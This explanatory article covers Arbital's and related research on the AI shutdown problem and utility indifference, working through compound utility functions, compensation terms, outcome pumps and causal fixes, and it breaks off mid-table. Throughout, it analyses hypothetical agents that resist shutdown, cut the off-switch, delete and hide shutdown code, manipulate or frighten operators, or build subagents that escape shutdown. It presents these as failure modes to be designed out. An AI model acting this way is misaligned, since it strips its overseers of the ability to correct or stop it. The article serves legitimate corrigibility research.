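# Arbital on utility indifference and the shutdown problem

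## How Arbital frames the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. The problem is how to design a capable agent that shuts down safely on command and neither resists the command nor seeks it. In the usual version, the agent pursues one goal until someone presses a button, then pursues another, which amounts to switching itself off without doing harm. Utility indifference is an approach in which designers try to make the agent value the two outcomes, a press and no press, equally. Several articles on Arbital, a wiki-like website of the mid-2010s, explain both the problem and this approach step by step.

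Arbital's founders hoped it would become the successor to Wikipedia. In *What's up with Arbital?* the team recounts how it tried to provide intuitive explanations and a home for online debate, and failed at both. It could not find enough people willing to write good mathematical explanations. The project ended in 2017, leaving a large stock of writing on mathematics and AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had written about a quarter of a million words of it, according to the 2025 announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. The team behind the discussion forum LessWrong worked with MIRI that year to move the public articles there. An older mirror on the site GreaterWrong also has them.

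Yudkowsky (2016) stated the task in a few lines in *Shutdown problem* on 28 March 2016, and the article was last updated on 13 February 2017. *Utility indifference* gives the full argument. It also comments on press coverage of Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau's 2016 work on learning agents that do not learn to avoid interruption, so its final text dates from that year or later. These articles are more working notes than finished papers. In *Corrigibility*, the passage on utility indifference still opens with an instruction to "explain utility indifference".

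### Why an agent with a goal resists being switched off

The argument uses a standard model of choice, in which an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 3, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to produce an outcome worth 2. Adding 100 to the utility of every outcome changes none of the agent's choices. When alignment researchers write that such an agent "wants" something, they mean only that actions leading to it have higher expected utility.

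Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* raises the question of why an AI would follow this model just because academics like it. The usual defence is that an agent whose choices do not fit the model wastes resources. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can keep charging it a small fee for each swap until it has lost a lot of money and holds what it started with. The model is therefore an idealisation of a competent agent, not a description of a particular program.

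Suppose the agent's goal is now to make paperclips. It expects to make 1,000,000 this year if nobody interferes, and 200,000 if its operators switch it off in the spring, which it thinks is 10% likely. If it leaves the off-switch alone, it expects to make 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 200,000 = 920,000 paperclips. Cutting the wire to the switch takes time in which it could have made 3,000 paperclips, but removes the risk of being switched off. The agent therefore cuts the wire, because it then expects to make 997,000.

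That sum has no term for survival. If the operators planned to replace the agent with a machine that would make 2,000,000 paperclips, the same arithmetic would favour letting them. The agent protects itself only because staying on is ordinarily the best available way to get paperclips made. The same holds for very modest goals. Yudkowsky's example is an agent whose goal is to bring its user coffee, which it can't do if someone has switched it off. Alignment researchers call avoiding shutdown a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step that helps with almost any final goal and so appears in agents whose goals are otherwise unrelated.

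How much of this applies to a given system depends on what the system understands. In *Corrigibility*, the first paper to treat the problem at length, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that making a simple program stop at the press of a button is straightforward. The problem arises when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button. Arbital calls the resulting resistance Difficulty 1, and also makes it conditional on the agent knowing enough about the world to connect being switched off with failing to achieve its goal.

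### From shutdown code to wanting to shut down

Arbital argues that an agent able to edit its own code would remove a shutdown function that its programmers had added. Such a function is the obvious remedy, and it would save the agent's state to disk and halt the agent whenever someone pressed the button.

The original program, P, searches for ways to make paperclips and is well suited to the task. When it considers rewriting itself, it expects no rewrite to produce more paperclips, so it leaves its code as it is. An agent is reflectively consistent if it is able to rewrite its own code but would not want to. Adding the shutdown function produces a different program, P′, whose core search still ranks options by paperclips. Once the agent's model of the world covers its own code, it can predict that the added lines will reduce paperclip production when the shutdown button is pressed, so deleting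 them becomes another way to make paperclips. It may also hide the deletion, because programmers who noticed would put the lines back. P′ is reflectively inconsistent because the programmers changed its behavior without changing its goal.

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalising the agent for deleting the function, blocking the button and every other form of tampering the programmers can think of. A penalty leaves the motive in place, so the agent looks for a method the penalty does not cover. Even if it finds none, they argue, the programmers have built a machine that spends its effort looking for a way around them. They compare adding penalties to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. This objection is partly a judgement about engineering practice, and a designer who expects the agent to stay fairly weak could reasonably judge differently. The narrower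 point about self-editing does not depend on that judgement, since it requires only an unchanged goal and the ability to rewrite code.

Arbital therefore moves shutdown from the agent's code into its goal. The agent needs a new program, P*, and a new utility function, U*, such that an agent maximising U* would want its code to be P*. U* is a compound function that scores outcomes by the normal utility function, U_X, in worlds where no one presses the button, and by the shutdown utility function, U_Y, in worlds where someone does. An agent with this goal has its own reason to stop when told, and if it found that its code lacked a shutdown function, it would write one. Arbital's Goal 1 is that the agent should approve of its shutdown function, keep it or add it if missing, and pass the behaviour on to any subagents or successors it builds. Without the last requirement, an agent could switch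 itself off while a program it wrote carried on making paperclips.

With the goal now depending on the button, the button becomes worth controlling. Let π₁ be the agent's best plan for worlds without a press and π₂ its best plan for worlds with one. If p is the probability of a press, the agent expects

(1 − p) · E[U_X | π₁] + p · E[U_Y | π₂],

where E[U_X | π₁] is the expected utility of π₁ as U_X measures it, and likewise for U_Y. Suppose π₁ is worth 10 and π₂ is worth 4. At p = 0.5 the agent expects 7, and if it can bring p down to zero it expects 10, so it guards the button. Make π₂ worth 15 instead and the agent expects 12.5 at even odds and 15 if a press is certain, so it tries to get the button pressed. Only an exact tie removes the incentive. U_X and U_Y measure different things on scales that somebody had to choose, and nothing makes their best attainable values agree. This is Difficulty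 2.

An agent that is eager to be switched off can be dangerous, at least if it cannot reach the shutdown button itself. Operators press the button when they see alarming behaviour, and Soares and colleagues observe that an agent that wants a press strongly enough could do damage on purpose to frighten them into it. Goal 2 therefore says that the agent should not try to prevent or cause a press.

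### The switch problem

Put together, the two goals give what Arbital calls the switch problem. It takes a satisfactory U_Y as given and asks how to make an agent change from one utility function to the other at the press of a button, under three conditions:

1. The agent wants to preserve the button and the switching behaviour, even if it can modify itself.
2. The agent does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
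3. The agent does not try to cause a press.

Meeting all three at once is difficult. An agent that placed no value on what happens after the button is pressed would have little reason to preserve the mechanism that responds to the press, while an agent that does value what happens afterward gains a preference about whether the button is pressed. Arbital describes the problem as harder than it sounds and lists it as open.

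Other statements of the problem set slightly different requirements. LessWrong's *Shutdown problem*, the current version of Yudkowsky's short article, requires in its basic form only that the switch determine which function the agent optimises and that the agent have no incentive to cause or prevent a press. It lists an agent that wants the switch to exist, and repairs it after damage, among the "harder versions". Soares and colleagues list five requirements: the agent must shut down on a press, not prevent a press, not cause one, build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise maximise U_X. The last requirement rules out trivial solutions, such as an agent that never does anything and so never interferes with its button.

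They also disagree about how helpful the agent should be. Soares and colleagues say a correctable agent should tend to repair a broken safety measure, or at least report the damage. Arbital includes rebuilding a destroyed button only in a stronger, optional form of the idea, because designers might prefer an agent that stays passive about its own shutdown.

Arbital studies a button that chooses between two goals because the problem is part of two larger ones. One is value learning, the attempt to have an agent learn what people value from observation when nobody can write those values down. In any such scheme the agent's utility function depends on something it observes, and the button is the simplest case, an observation with two possible results. Both of the button's difficulties carry over to value learning. Suppose an agent's goal is to provide whatever people say they want. If the code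 merely overwrites the goal when people answer, and the existing goal gives the agent no reason to accept the change, an agent that can edit itself will remove the code that does this. If the goal itself refers to the answers, the agent does best by steering people towards answers that are easy to satisfy. A method that let a goal depend on a button without giving the agent a reason to control the button would be a first step towards letting goals depend on richer evidence.

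The other is corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let its makers correct, change or stop it. By default an agent resists changes to its goal for the same reason that it resists shutdown. Arbital's example is a stamp collector. If its programmers altered it to prefer bottle caps, the future would contain fewer stamps. The agent judges the alteration by its current preferences, so it has reason to block the change or deceive the people proposing it. Avoiding shutdown, the bluntest form of correction, is one instance of this wider resistance. According to the article on utility indifference, researchers who learned to remove that one incentive "might possibly" learn something general about removing others. Soares and colleagues do not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents, and they think it quite likely that an eventual account of corrigible reasoning will look nothing like a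 combination of two utility functions. They value the toy problem because it is precise enough to show when a proposed solution fails.

### What the agent should want after a press

The switch problem assumes that somebody has already written U_Y. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* covers the problem of writing it, and warns that this problem "probably seems deceptively trivial".

The simplest candidate for U_Y gives every outcome the same score, but this doesn't ensure that the agent will do nothing. A utility function affects behaviour only by ranking actions, and here they all tie. What the machine does then depends on how its builders happened to program the search, or on which processes were already running. Arbital warns that these processes would keep running, and that the resulting behaviour might be coherent and harmful. Doing nothing is one specific course of action among many,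 so U_Y has to rank it above the rest.

A related article, *Low impact*, shows how designers can create a tie without noticing. Suppose they tell an agent to affect as few things as possible. Every movement, even the twitch of a thumb, has tiny gravitational effects that eventually touch everything in reach. Every action therefore scores the maximum impact and gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't influence which one the agent takes.

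Suppose instead that U_Y rewards the agent for being off, and scores each action by the probability that the agent stays off. Ordinary suspension might achieve 99.9%. A person or an accident could still restart the machine, so a maximiser has reason to eliminate the remaining 0.1%. Before shutting down, it could build a helper to make sure it is never reactivated. In Arbital's version, the original agent does shut down, as U_Y rewards, but the helper assimilates all the matter in the universe to rule out the last remote possibility of reactivation.

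A commenter on the article proposed that the agent be satisfied once the probability of its running a fixed power-off routine exceeds 99.999%, so that it gains nothing by raising the probability further. The same commenter noted that an agent might get around this by first copying itself elsewhere. The threshold also brings back the problem of ties, because every plan that clears it scores the same, including plans that involve doing something terrible before shutdown.

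Arbital adds two requirements for proposed answers. The first rules out answers like a rock, which harmlessly does nothing whatever utility function anyone ascribes to it, and so is no help to a designer. The agent's harmlessness must come from its goal rather than from a lack of ability. A shutdown utility function therefore has to make a generally intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else, where the same agent would make paperclips if its designers had given it a paperclip function instead.

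The other requirement is that the function be "omni-safe", meaning that the agent must shut down safely even if it can choose any outcome as a direct action. The idea comes from Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the code would then do harm, the designers should treat that as a bug now, however unlikely such power may be. The article compares this to a space agency finding that a rare alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket's engines. The engineers would fix the program without asking how soon the planets will line up. The reward for staying off fails this test because the outcome in which the agent is least likely to be switched back on is probably one in which no people are left to do it.

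The standard is demanding, and a reader of that article objected to applying it to systems made of many parts. The reader asked whether the whole system must stay safe if one component becomes omniscient while the rest do not, doubted that such a gap would open up unnoticed in practice, and thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a gap is tolerable. The reply was that the system should detect the gap and limit the runaway part, suspend itself to disk or otherwise fail safely. That answer is reasonable for most of an AI's behaviour but less useful for U_Y, which has to define safe suspension and so has no safer mode to fall back on.

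Arbital also describes a more ambitious target, an abort utility function. An agent with this function would call off all its earlier plans and actions with as few side effects as possible, then suspend itself in a way that preserves its log files, so that its makers could study what it had been doing. Arbital recommends solving plain shutdown first. That order makes sense for research, but a working button would often need the harder version, because an agent that needs to be stopped is usually in the middle of a task. The article on utility indifference already describes its "suspend" component as halting current tasks to minimise their further impact, which is closer to an abort than to simply powering off.

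Soares and colleagues give an example that shows why the two are hard to separate. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world can save itself to disk and cut the power. But if the agent has begun constructing a building when the order comes, letting go of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby. If it instead takes down everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the command. A rule that it first dispose of anything dangerous risks what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where an agent follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. Soares and colleagues leave the question open. For the rest of their analysis, they assume that the programmers already have a good U_Y, which they call unrealistic.

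## Joining two utility functions and compensating for a button press

The simple compound function that gives an agent a reason to control its button is what Arbital calls naive compounding:

U_1(o) = U_X(o) if outcome o contains no press, and U_Y(o) if it contains one.

An agent with this function will even give up some U_X to control the button. Suppose its best plan is worth 100 without a press and 10 with one, and it thinks a press is 50% likely. It expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. If it gives up 5 units of U_X to distract its operators, the chance of a press falls to 10%. It then expects 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5, so it distracts them. It would give up anything up to 40 units for the same effect. If shutting down is worth 150 instead of 10, the agent expects 125 without interfering. Giving up 5 units to raise the chance of a press to 90% increases this to 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 150 = 144.5,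 so it tries to get itself shut down.

Soares and colleagues prove the general result in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent takes a final action. U_Y gives a score of c to any final action that counts as shutting down, and a lower score to everything else. Theorem 1 concerns an initial action that yields less U_X than an alternative but makes a press less likely. There is always a threshold for c below which the agent prefers this action. Theorem 2 states that if the action instead makes a press more likely, there is a threshold above which the agent prefers it.

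In the example, an agent that distracts the operators loses 5 units in the half of cases where they would have left the button alone anyway, and gets 95 instead of c in a further 40% of cases. It gains on average when 0.4 × (95 − c) is more than 0.5 × 5, which means when c is below 88.75. By the same reasoning, the agent gives up 5 units to bring about a press when c is above 101.25. Between those values it leaves the button alone, because neither kind of interference increases its expected utility. But if interfering uses up only 1 unit, the safe range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. A very capable agent will presumably find ways to interfere that lose it little utility, and as that loss approaches zero, the only safe value is 100, which is what the agent can get without a press.

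Not every action that fits the conditions of Theorem 1 is manipulative. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent obey shutdown commands, which reassures its programmers and makes a press less likely. The theorem shows only that if an action of this kind is manipulative, the agent will take it when c is low enough. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three further theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause a press even when they have to give something up to do so.

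### Why a fixed correction fails

A designer could set c to 100, but Arbital points out that nobody can foresee the best plan a capable agent will find, so nobody knows in advance what number to choose. Even a correct guess soon becomes wrong as the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues describe an initially indifferent agent that wins the lottery. If its prospects without a press rise from 100 to 1,000 while shutdown is still worth 100, it has a strong incentive to prevent a press. It has an incentive to get the button pressed if it suffers a loss and those prospects fall to 40.

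The balance can also fail when only the agent's knowledge changes. A commenter worked out such a case in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an early LessWrong discussion of Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making an agent indifferent to its own destruction. The agent at first thinks it is equally likely to have a backup copy or not. Surviving is worth 2 either way. Being destroyed is worth 2 with a backup and 0 without one, or 1 on average, so the designers make the agent indifferent by adding 1 to every outcome in which it is destroyed. If the agent then discovers that it has no backup, destruction is worth 0 + 1 = 1 and survival is still worth 2, so it resists being destroyed.

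### Adding a compensation term

The correction therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Arbital's next formula, "naive indifference", adds a compensation term θ to the pressed case:

U_2(o) = U_X(o) if o contains no press, and U_Y(o) + θ if it contains one,

where θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y].

Each maximum is the highest expected utility that any available action offers under that function. Because θ is the same for every outcome with a press, it does not affect what the agent does once someone has pressed the button. It only changes how the pressed case compares with the unpressed one.

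Armstrong's LessWrong post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains compensation with the example of a donor who gives £10 a day to one charity and thinks money given to another does a tenth as much good. Someone who wants the donor to switch only needs to give £9 to the first charity. The donor then neither gains nor loses by switching, because their own £10 still does £1 worth of good at the second.

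In the running example, θ is 100 − 10 = 90, which makes the pressed case worth 100, the same as the unpressed case. The agent therefore expects 100 whatever the chance of a press, and spending 5 units to distract its operators would only leave it worse off. When shutdown is worth 150, θ is −50, and the agent no longer has a reason to seek a press. If a lottery win raises the value of the unpressed case to 1,000, θ rises to 990 and the two cases remain equal.

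This works for a single decision. Over a series of decisions, θ changes, and the designers have to choose which value of θ the agent uses when it thinks about its future. Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of the *Corrigibility* paper, argued that either choice causes problems.

Suppose the agent judges the future by today's θ of 90. If it wins the lottery tomorrow, it will by that measure get 1,000 without a press and only 100 with one, so today it wants its future self to prevent a press. But its future self will use a θ of 990 and won't care whether the button is pressed. Arbital calls this disagreement between the agent and its future self dynamic inconsistency. If the agent can edit its own code, it has a reason to fix θ at 90 before θ changes. A commenter in the early LessWrong discussion had already raised much the same objection, writing that a trader could exploit an agent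 whose utilities shift with each new piece of information, and that the agent would remove the shifting at its next self-improvement.

Designers can avoid this disagreement by writing the recalculation into the utility function, so that the agent values each future using the θ it will hold there. But this creates a different problem. Suppose deleting its shutdown code would save the agent a little memory and gain it 1 unit of U_X. If someone then pressed the button, the agent would keep operating, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_Y.

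| | Keep the shutdown code | Delete it |
|---|---|---|
| No press: U_X | 100 | 101 |
| Press: U_Y alone | 10 | −1,000 |
| θ | 90 | 1,101 |
| Press: U_Y + θ | 100 | 101 |

Deleting the code makes the pressed case far worse by U_Y, but θ rises enough to offset that loss and match the extra unit of U_X. Both cases are now worth 101, so the agent deletes the code. It would do so even if the loss were a million units or the gain were a hundredth of a unit.

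Arbital traces the failure to the minus sign in θ, and advises "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The negative term only cancels the positive one, so the agent gives U_Y no weight when it plans ahead, rather than aiming for a low U_Y. If keeping the code took no resources, the agent would be indifferent between keeping and deleting it. But code takes up memory, and making sure it still works takes effort, so an exact tie is unlikely.

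Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, studied a correction that subtracts a fraction, 1 − ε, of the value the agent expects under its new goal. When ε is zero, the agent would be willing to delete itself and hand control to a subagent that kept the old goal permanently. When ε is positive, the cancellation is incomplete, so the agent has some reason to protect the coming change, but in some situations it also sacrifices part of its present goal to do better at the next one.

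In the running example, an ε of 0.01 is enough to make the agent keep the shutdown code. At even odds of a press, keeping the code is worth 100.05 and deleting it is worth 96. However, if the agent keeps the code, a press is now worth 100.1 and no press is worth 100, so the agent has a slight reason to get the button pressed. Armstrong's model does not have this problem, because the goal changes at a set time and there is no button for the agent to influence.

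### What the compensated agent maximises

Soares and colleagues use a slightly different correction, which makes it possible to prove exactly what the agent does. Instead of comparing two maxima, they compare what the agent expects in each case after a given first action a:

f(a) = E[U_X | no press, a] − E[U_Y | press, a].

The agent's utility is U_X if the button is not pressed and U_Y + f(a) if it is, where f depends only on the agent's first action, a. By the time the agent chooses its final action, f is a constant and cannot affect the choice, so after a press the agent does whatever U_Y ranks highest. The expectations that define f can therefore be worked out without knowing f. This means the definition is not circular, even though those expectations depend on the agent's final action and the agent's utility function contains f.

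The expected utility of the first action is

P(no press | a) × E[U_X | no press, a] + P(press | a) × (E[U_Y | press, a] + f(a)).

Substituting the definition of f into the second bracket makes the two U_Y terms cancel, which leaves E[U_X | no press, a]. Both brackets now hold the same quantity and the two probabilities add up to one, so the whole expression reduces to

E[U_X | no press, a].

By Theorem 4, the agent prefers whichever first action does better by U_X, assuming nobody presses the button. The probability of a press no longer appears as a separate factor, so the agent won't give up even a tiny amount of U_X merely to change it. The probability can still matter indirectly. If a press depends on other events, it changes which outcomes are left in the "no press" case, which gives the agent an incentive to use the button to "prevent" bad luck.

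U_Y has disappeared from the expression as well. By Theorem 6, if one action does better than another by any amount of U_X in the unpressed case, the agent takes it, however much worse it is by U_Y in the pressed case. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent about to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but that would take some time and computing power. The agent won't use any of either to prevent runaway machinery, however heavily U_Y penalizes it.

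The theorem assumes only that safety requires some sacrifice, not that the agent has bad intentions or unusual power. Soares and colleagues also argue that this behaviour follows from one of their own requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a U_X maximiser until somebody presses the button has to neglect its shutdown machinery, because a real U_X maximiser would. Designers who want the machinery maintained must accept some loss of U_X, and the paper leaves open how much. Requiring the agent to maintain it whatever the loss would not solve the problem, since the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

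### Armstrong's versions and Arbital's restatement

Arbital says Armstrong proposed U_2 in a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and calls U_2 the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. The idea of compensation does come from Armstrong's 2010 report, *Utility indifference*, but the formula there differs from U_2.

The report imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. Normally the AI would first take control of the explosives or the guard. To remove that incentive, Armstrong makes the explosion depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, which comes out as 1 (explosion) or 0 (no explosion). The designers make 1 very likely. They then replace the AI's utility function u with a new one, v. For worlds in which X comes out as 0, or never takes place, v is the same as u. For worlds in which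 it comes out as 1,

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

Here E is a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to X. U(E1) is the average of u over the worlds in E where X is 1, and U(E0) is the average over those where X is 0. The correction replaces the average value of an explosion with the average value of a failed one, given that history. Armstrong proves that v has the same average over E0 and E1, and that before X the agent is indifferent to how likely the explosion is.

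Giving each history its own correction also handles the case where the backup is missing. Whether the agent has a backup is part of its history, so an explosion gets a correction of 0 in worlds with a backup and 2 in worlds without one. The explosion is then worth 2 in both, so the agent has no reason to resist when it discovers which world it is in. The corrections belong to a single function fixed at the start, so the agent has no future value of θ to disagree with.

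The report has no counterpart to U_Y, because an agent that has been blown up needs no further goal. It also uses averages weighted by the agent's own probabilities instead of a maximum. The cancellation that ruins U_2 is already present, since v gives no weight to how well things go after an explosion, but it does little harm here because the guard wants the agent to ignore the explosives and does not need it to look after them. Armstrong did warn that "great care" would be needed to maintain indifference in an AI that improves itself.

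The second function had appeared by June 2014, in the post that compares compensation to paying a donor. There Armstrong wanted an agent to pursue one utility function and later accept another in its place. His first attempt followed the donor example closely and measured both futures by the old function. It failed when the new function was simply the old one minus 10. Such a change makes no difference to the agent's behaviour, so the compensation came to zero, yet the agent's score fell by 10 and it resisted. Armstrong's remedy was to subtract what the agent expects under the new function. In the notation used here, the agent's utility after the change becomes

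U_Y + E[U_X | no change] − E[U_Y | change].

Utility functions have no natural zero. The minus sign that Arbital warns against subtracts U_Y's expected value so that an arbitrary choice of zero doesn't give the agent a reason to want or resist the change. Any repair that drops this term has to solve that problem another way.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, formalized this version using a signal that has a tiny chance of being blocked. He proved that the agent acts purely on the old function before the change and purely on the new one after it. A short note from June 2016, *Indifference utility functions*, adds an explicit button press and combines everything in one utility function. Its compensation compares two kinds of worlds where someone pressed the button, those where the change failed and those where it went through. Arbital's U_2 is best read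 as a simplified restatement of this family of proposals. It has the second function of the later versions but leaves out the random event, and it uses maxima where they use conditional averages.

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, write that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure in Theorem 6 but still makes agents act as if they held incorrect beliefs. They cite his 2015 paper, which was then forthcoming, but its published text gives little support for the claim that his version avoids the failure. One of Armstrong's lemmas shows that the agent is indifferent between actions that affect only its future utility function. In the running example, the agent would again gain 1 unit and lose nothing by deleting the shutdown code. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug".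 He thought a small tweak might resolve the problems that Soares and colleagues describe, including the neglect of the updating machinery, but did not say what the tweak was.

The charge of incorrect beliefs has better support. Armstrong had considered making an AI believe that nobody would ever press the button, but rejected the idea because giving false beliefs to a very intelligent system could have unpredictable effects. His method instead changes the agent's values and leaves its predictions accurate. But until its values change, the agent chooses as though the signal were certain to be blocked, even though its designers have made blocking almost impossible. It will therefore accept bets that it has almost no chance of winning. A commenter on the 2010 proposal had pointed out that setting the agent's probability for the event to zero would produce the same behaviour.

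## Holding the probability of a press fixed

Arbital's next formula, "naive utility mixing", drops the compensation term and instead fixes how much weight each utility function gets:

U_3(a) = 0.75 · E[U_X | a, no press] + 0.25 · E[U_Y | a, press].

The agent scores each action a as though the probability of a press were always 25%. In the running example, the best plan is worth 100 without a press and 10 with one, so it scores 77.5 however likely a press really is. Giving up 5 units to distract the operators lowers the score to 73.75, so the agent leaves them alone. It also keeps its shutdown code, because deleting it would add 1 unit without a press but make the outcome worth −1,000 with one. That plan would score −174.25, with no θ to offset the loss.

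### The outcome pump

The agent can no longer gain by changing the weights, but it can still change which outcomes fall into each case. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. U_X is worth 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, and U_Y is worth 0 either way. If a press is unrelated to the asteroid, the agent scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

The agent now takes control of the button and commits to pressing it only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid has missed in every outcome without a press, so E[U_X | no press] is 100 and the score rises to 75. The asteroid is still 99% likely to hit, so the agent is now 99% likely to shut itself down. A space mission that cut the danger to 50% would score only 37.5 on its own. Once the agent has made its commitment, the mission would add nothing to the score, so the agent would not spend even a small amount on it.

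Arbital calls a button used in this way an outcome pump, after a fictional device in Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so an owner who chooses heads for a coin flip will get heads. It can also be set to reset only some futures. If it resets 99% of those with heads and 1% of those with tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Calculating a value "given no press" involves the same arithmetic, since the agent's promise excludes asteroid strikes from that case and the probabilities of the remaining outcomes are scaled up. Unlike the fictional device, the promise changes only the agent's score and not what happens, but the agent behaves as if it could reduce the danger from the asteroid to 25%, or give a lottery ticket a 75% chance of winning.

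The compensated agent makes the same mistake, because before a press it maximises E[U_X | no press]. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 units of U_X on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, then no press means heads, so it expects 10 and builds the arm. If an arm that presses on heads already exists, the agent has a reason to remove it, so it may prevent some presses as well as cause others.

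In Fallenstein's version, the agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that will press the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. If the ticket costs 1 unit and the prize is worth 1,000, an agent that would otherwise expect 100 now scores 1,099, even when the chance of winning is one in a million. In practice, the ticket will almost certainly lose, and the agent will have caused its own shutdown.

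An agent that would shut itself down after losing a lottery has a reason to do damage after every disappointment if it can't reach its own button, because the damage could provoke someone else to press it. Soares and colleagues also describe operators who would shut the agent down if they heard news that the agent considers very good. The agent would then have an incentive to alter the operators.

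### Armstrong's random event

Armstrong's own construction is harder to exploit. In the version Fallenstein analysed, the random event is a rare fault in the wire that carries the shutdown command, and the agent switches to U_Y only if the command gets through. Until then, it acts as though no command will ever get through, so it shifts the probability of outcomes in which the wire works to those in which it fails.

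This makes the mechanical arm useless. If the arm presses the button on tails, the agent still counts the tails outcomes, as worlds where the coin came up tails and the wire failed. It expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as if it watches. This works only if the agent cannot influence the wire. If it can, it makes sure that somebody presses the button and arranges for the wire to fail only if its lottery ticket wins, which restores the pump. Fallenstein could see no way to build a pump when the agent cannot affect the wire, but had no proof that none exists.

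The agent is still willing to take bad bets. Suppose the wire has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of failing. The agent offers to make sure someone presses the button and to give a businessperson everything it owns if the signal gets through. If the wire fails, the businessperson must pay the agent ten times as much. The businessperson sees an almost certain profit and accepts. The agent also considers the deal excellent because it acts as though the wire is bound to fail, and it almost certainly loses everything. The deal also gives the agent a reason to cause a press, which the construction was supposed to prevent.

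### Choosing a stable action

The 25% in U_3 is arbitrary, and a more realistic figure would be a natural improvement. Armstrong's post *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests taking the probability of a press from a separate default policy instead of from the actions the agent is considering. A commenter objected that the default policy might be to act at random, in which case people might never press the button. The real agent would then be confident of no press and would put no effort into checking. Three years later, another commenter added that the lottery trick works here too, because the agent can still decide which outcomes accompany a press.

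Two AI researchers, Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, considered tying the figure to the agent's real behaviour. Arbital first sets out a simplified form of their rule, which it calls evidential. Let q be the probability of a press if the agent takes action a₀. The action is stable if, with q held fixed, no other action a gives a higher value of

(1 − q) · E[U_X | a, no press] + q · E[U_Y | a, press].

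The agent treats the probability of a press as fixed, but at a value that turns out to be correct. Arbital argues that the rule should fail because no stable action exists, and describes an agent that keeps changing its mind about the asteroid. Whether the agent keeps changing its mind depends on U_Y. The table compares a promise to press only if the asteroid strikes with a promise to press only if it misses.

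| Fixed chance of a press | Press only on a strike | Press only on a miss, if U_Y ignores the asteroid | Press only on a miss, if U_Y gives 10 for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 0.1 |

Promising to press on a strike makes a press 99% likely. If U_Y ignores the asteroid, this promise still scores best with the probability held at 99%, so it is stable. If U_Y gives 10 for a miss, pressing on a miss scores better at 99%. But that promise makes a press only 1% likely, and at 1% the agent again prefers to press on a strike. With only these two promises available, the agent alternates between them whenever U_Y values a miss at between about 1.01 and 9,900.

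So Arbital's claim is true for many shutdown utility functions but not all. Random choice can sometimes restore stability. When a miss is worth 10 under U_Y, the agent could choose its promise at random, with about a 92% chance of promising to press on a strike and otherwise promising to press on a miss. A press is then about 91% likely, and at that probability both promises score the same. This works only if the agent scores a random choice by averaging the scores of the two promises. A more serious problem is that stability doesn't remove the pump. A shutdown utility function that ignores asteroids is quite plausible, and an agent with one settles on the useless promise.

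### Cutting the button off from its causes

Soares and colleagues compare the pump to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might cure the fault, and Olah and Taylor's actual proposal uses it. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* presents the general method, which for the button amounts to choosing an action that maximises

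(1 − q) · E[U_X | a, do(no press)] + q · E[U_Y | a, do(press)],

where q is again the probability of a press that the chosen action itself produces. The do() operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Learning that the button is down tells an observer something about why it went down, such as an asteroid strike. The expression do(press) instead describes a world in which something from outside forces the button down and everything that would normally cause a press stays as it was.

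Once the button is cut off from its causes, the agent gains nothing by making promises about it. Whatever the agent commits to, the asteroid has a 1% chance of missing in the world where the button is forced to stay up, so the value under U_X is 1. A mission that cuts the chance of impact to 50% raises that value to 50, so the agent has a reason to launch one.

By Kakutani's fixed point theorem, a stable choice also always exists if the agent can choose at random. Taylor uses a game in which the agent has four options to show why randomness may be necessary.

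| Action | Does a press follow? | Value with the button forced up | Value with the button forced down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
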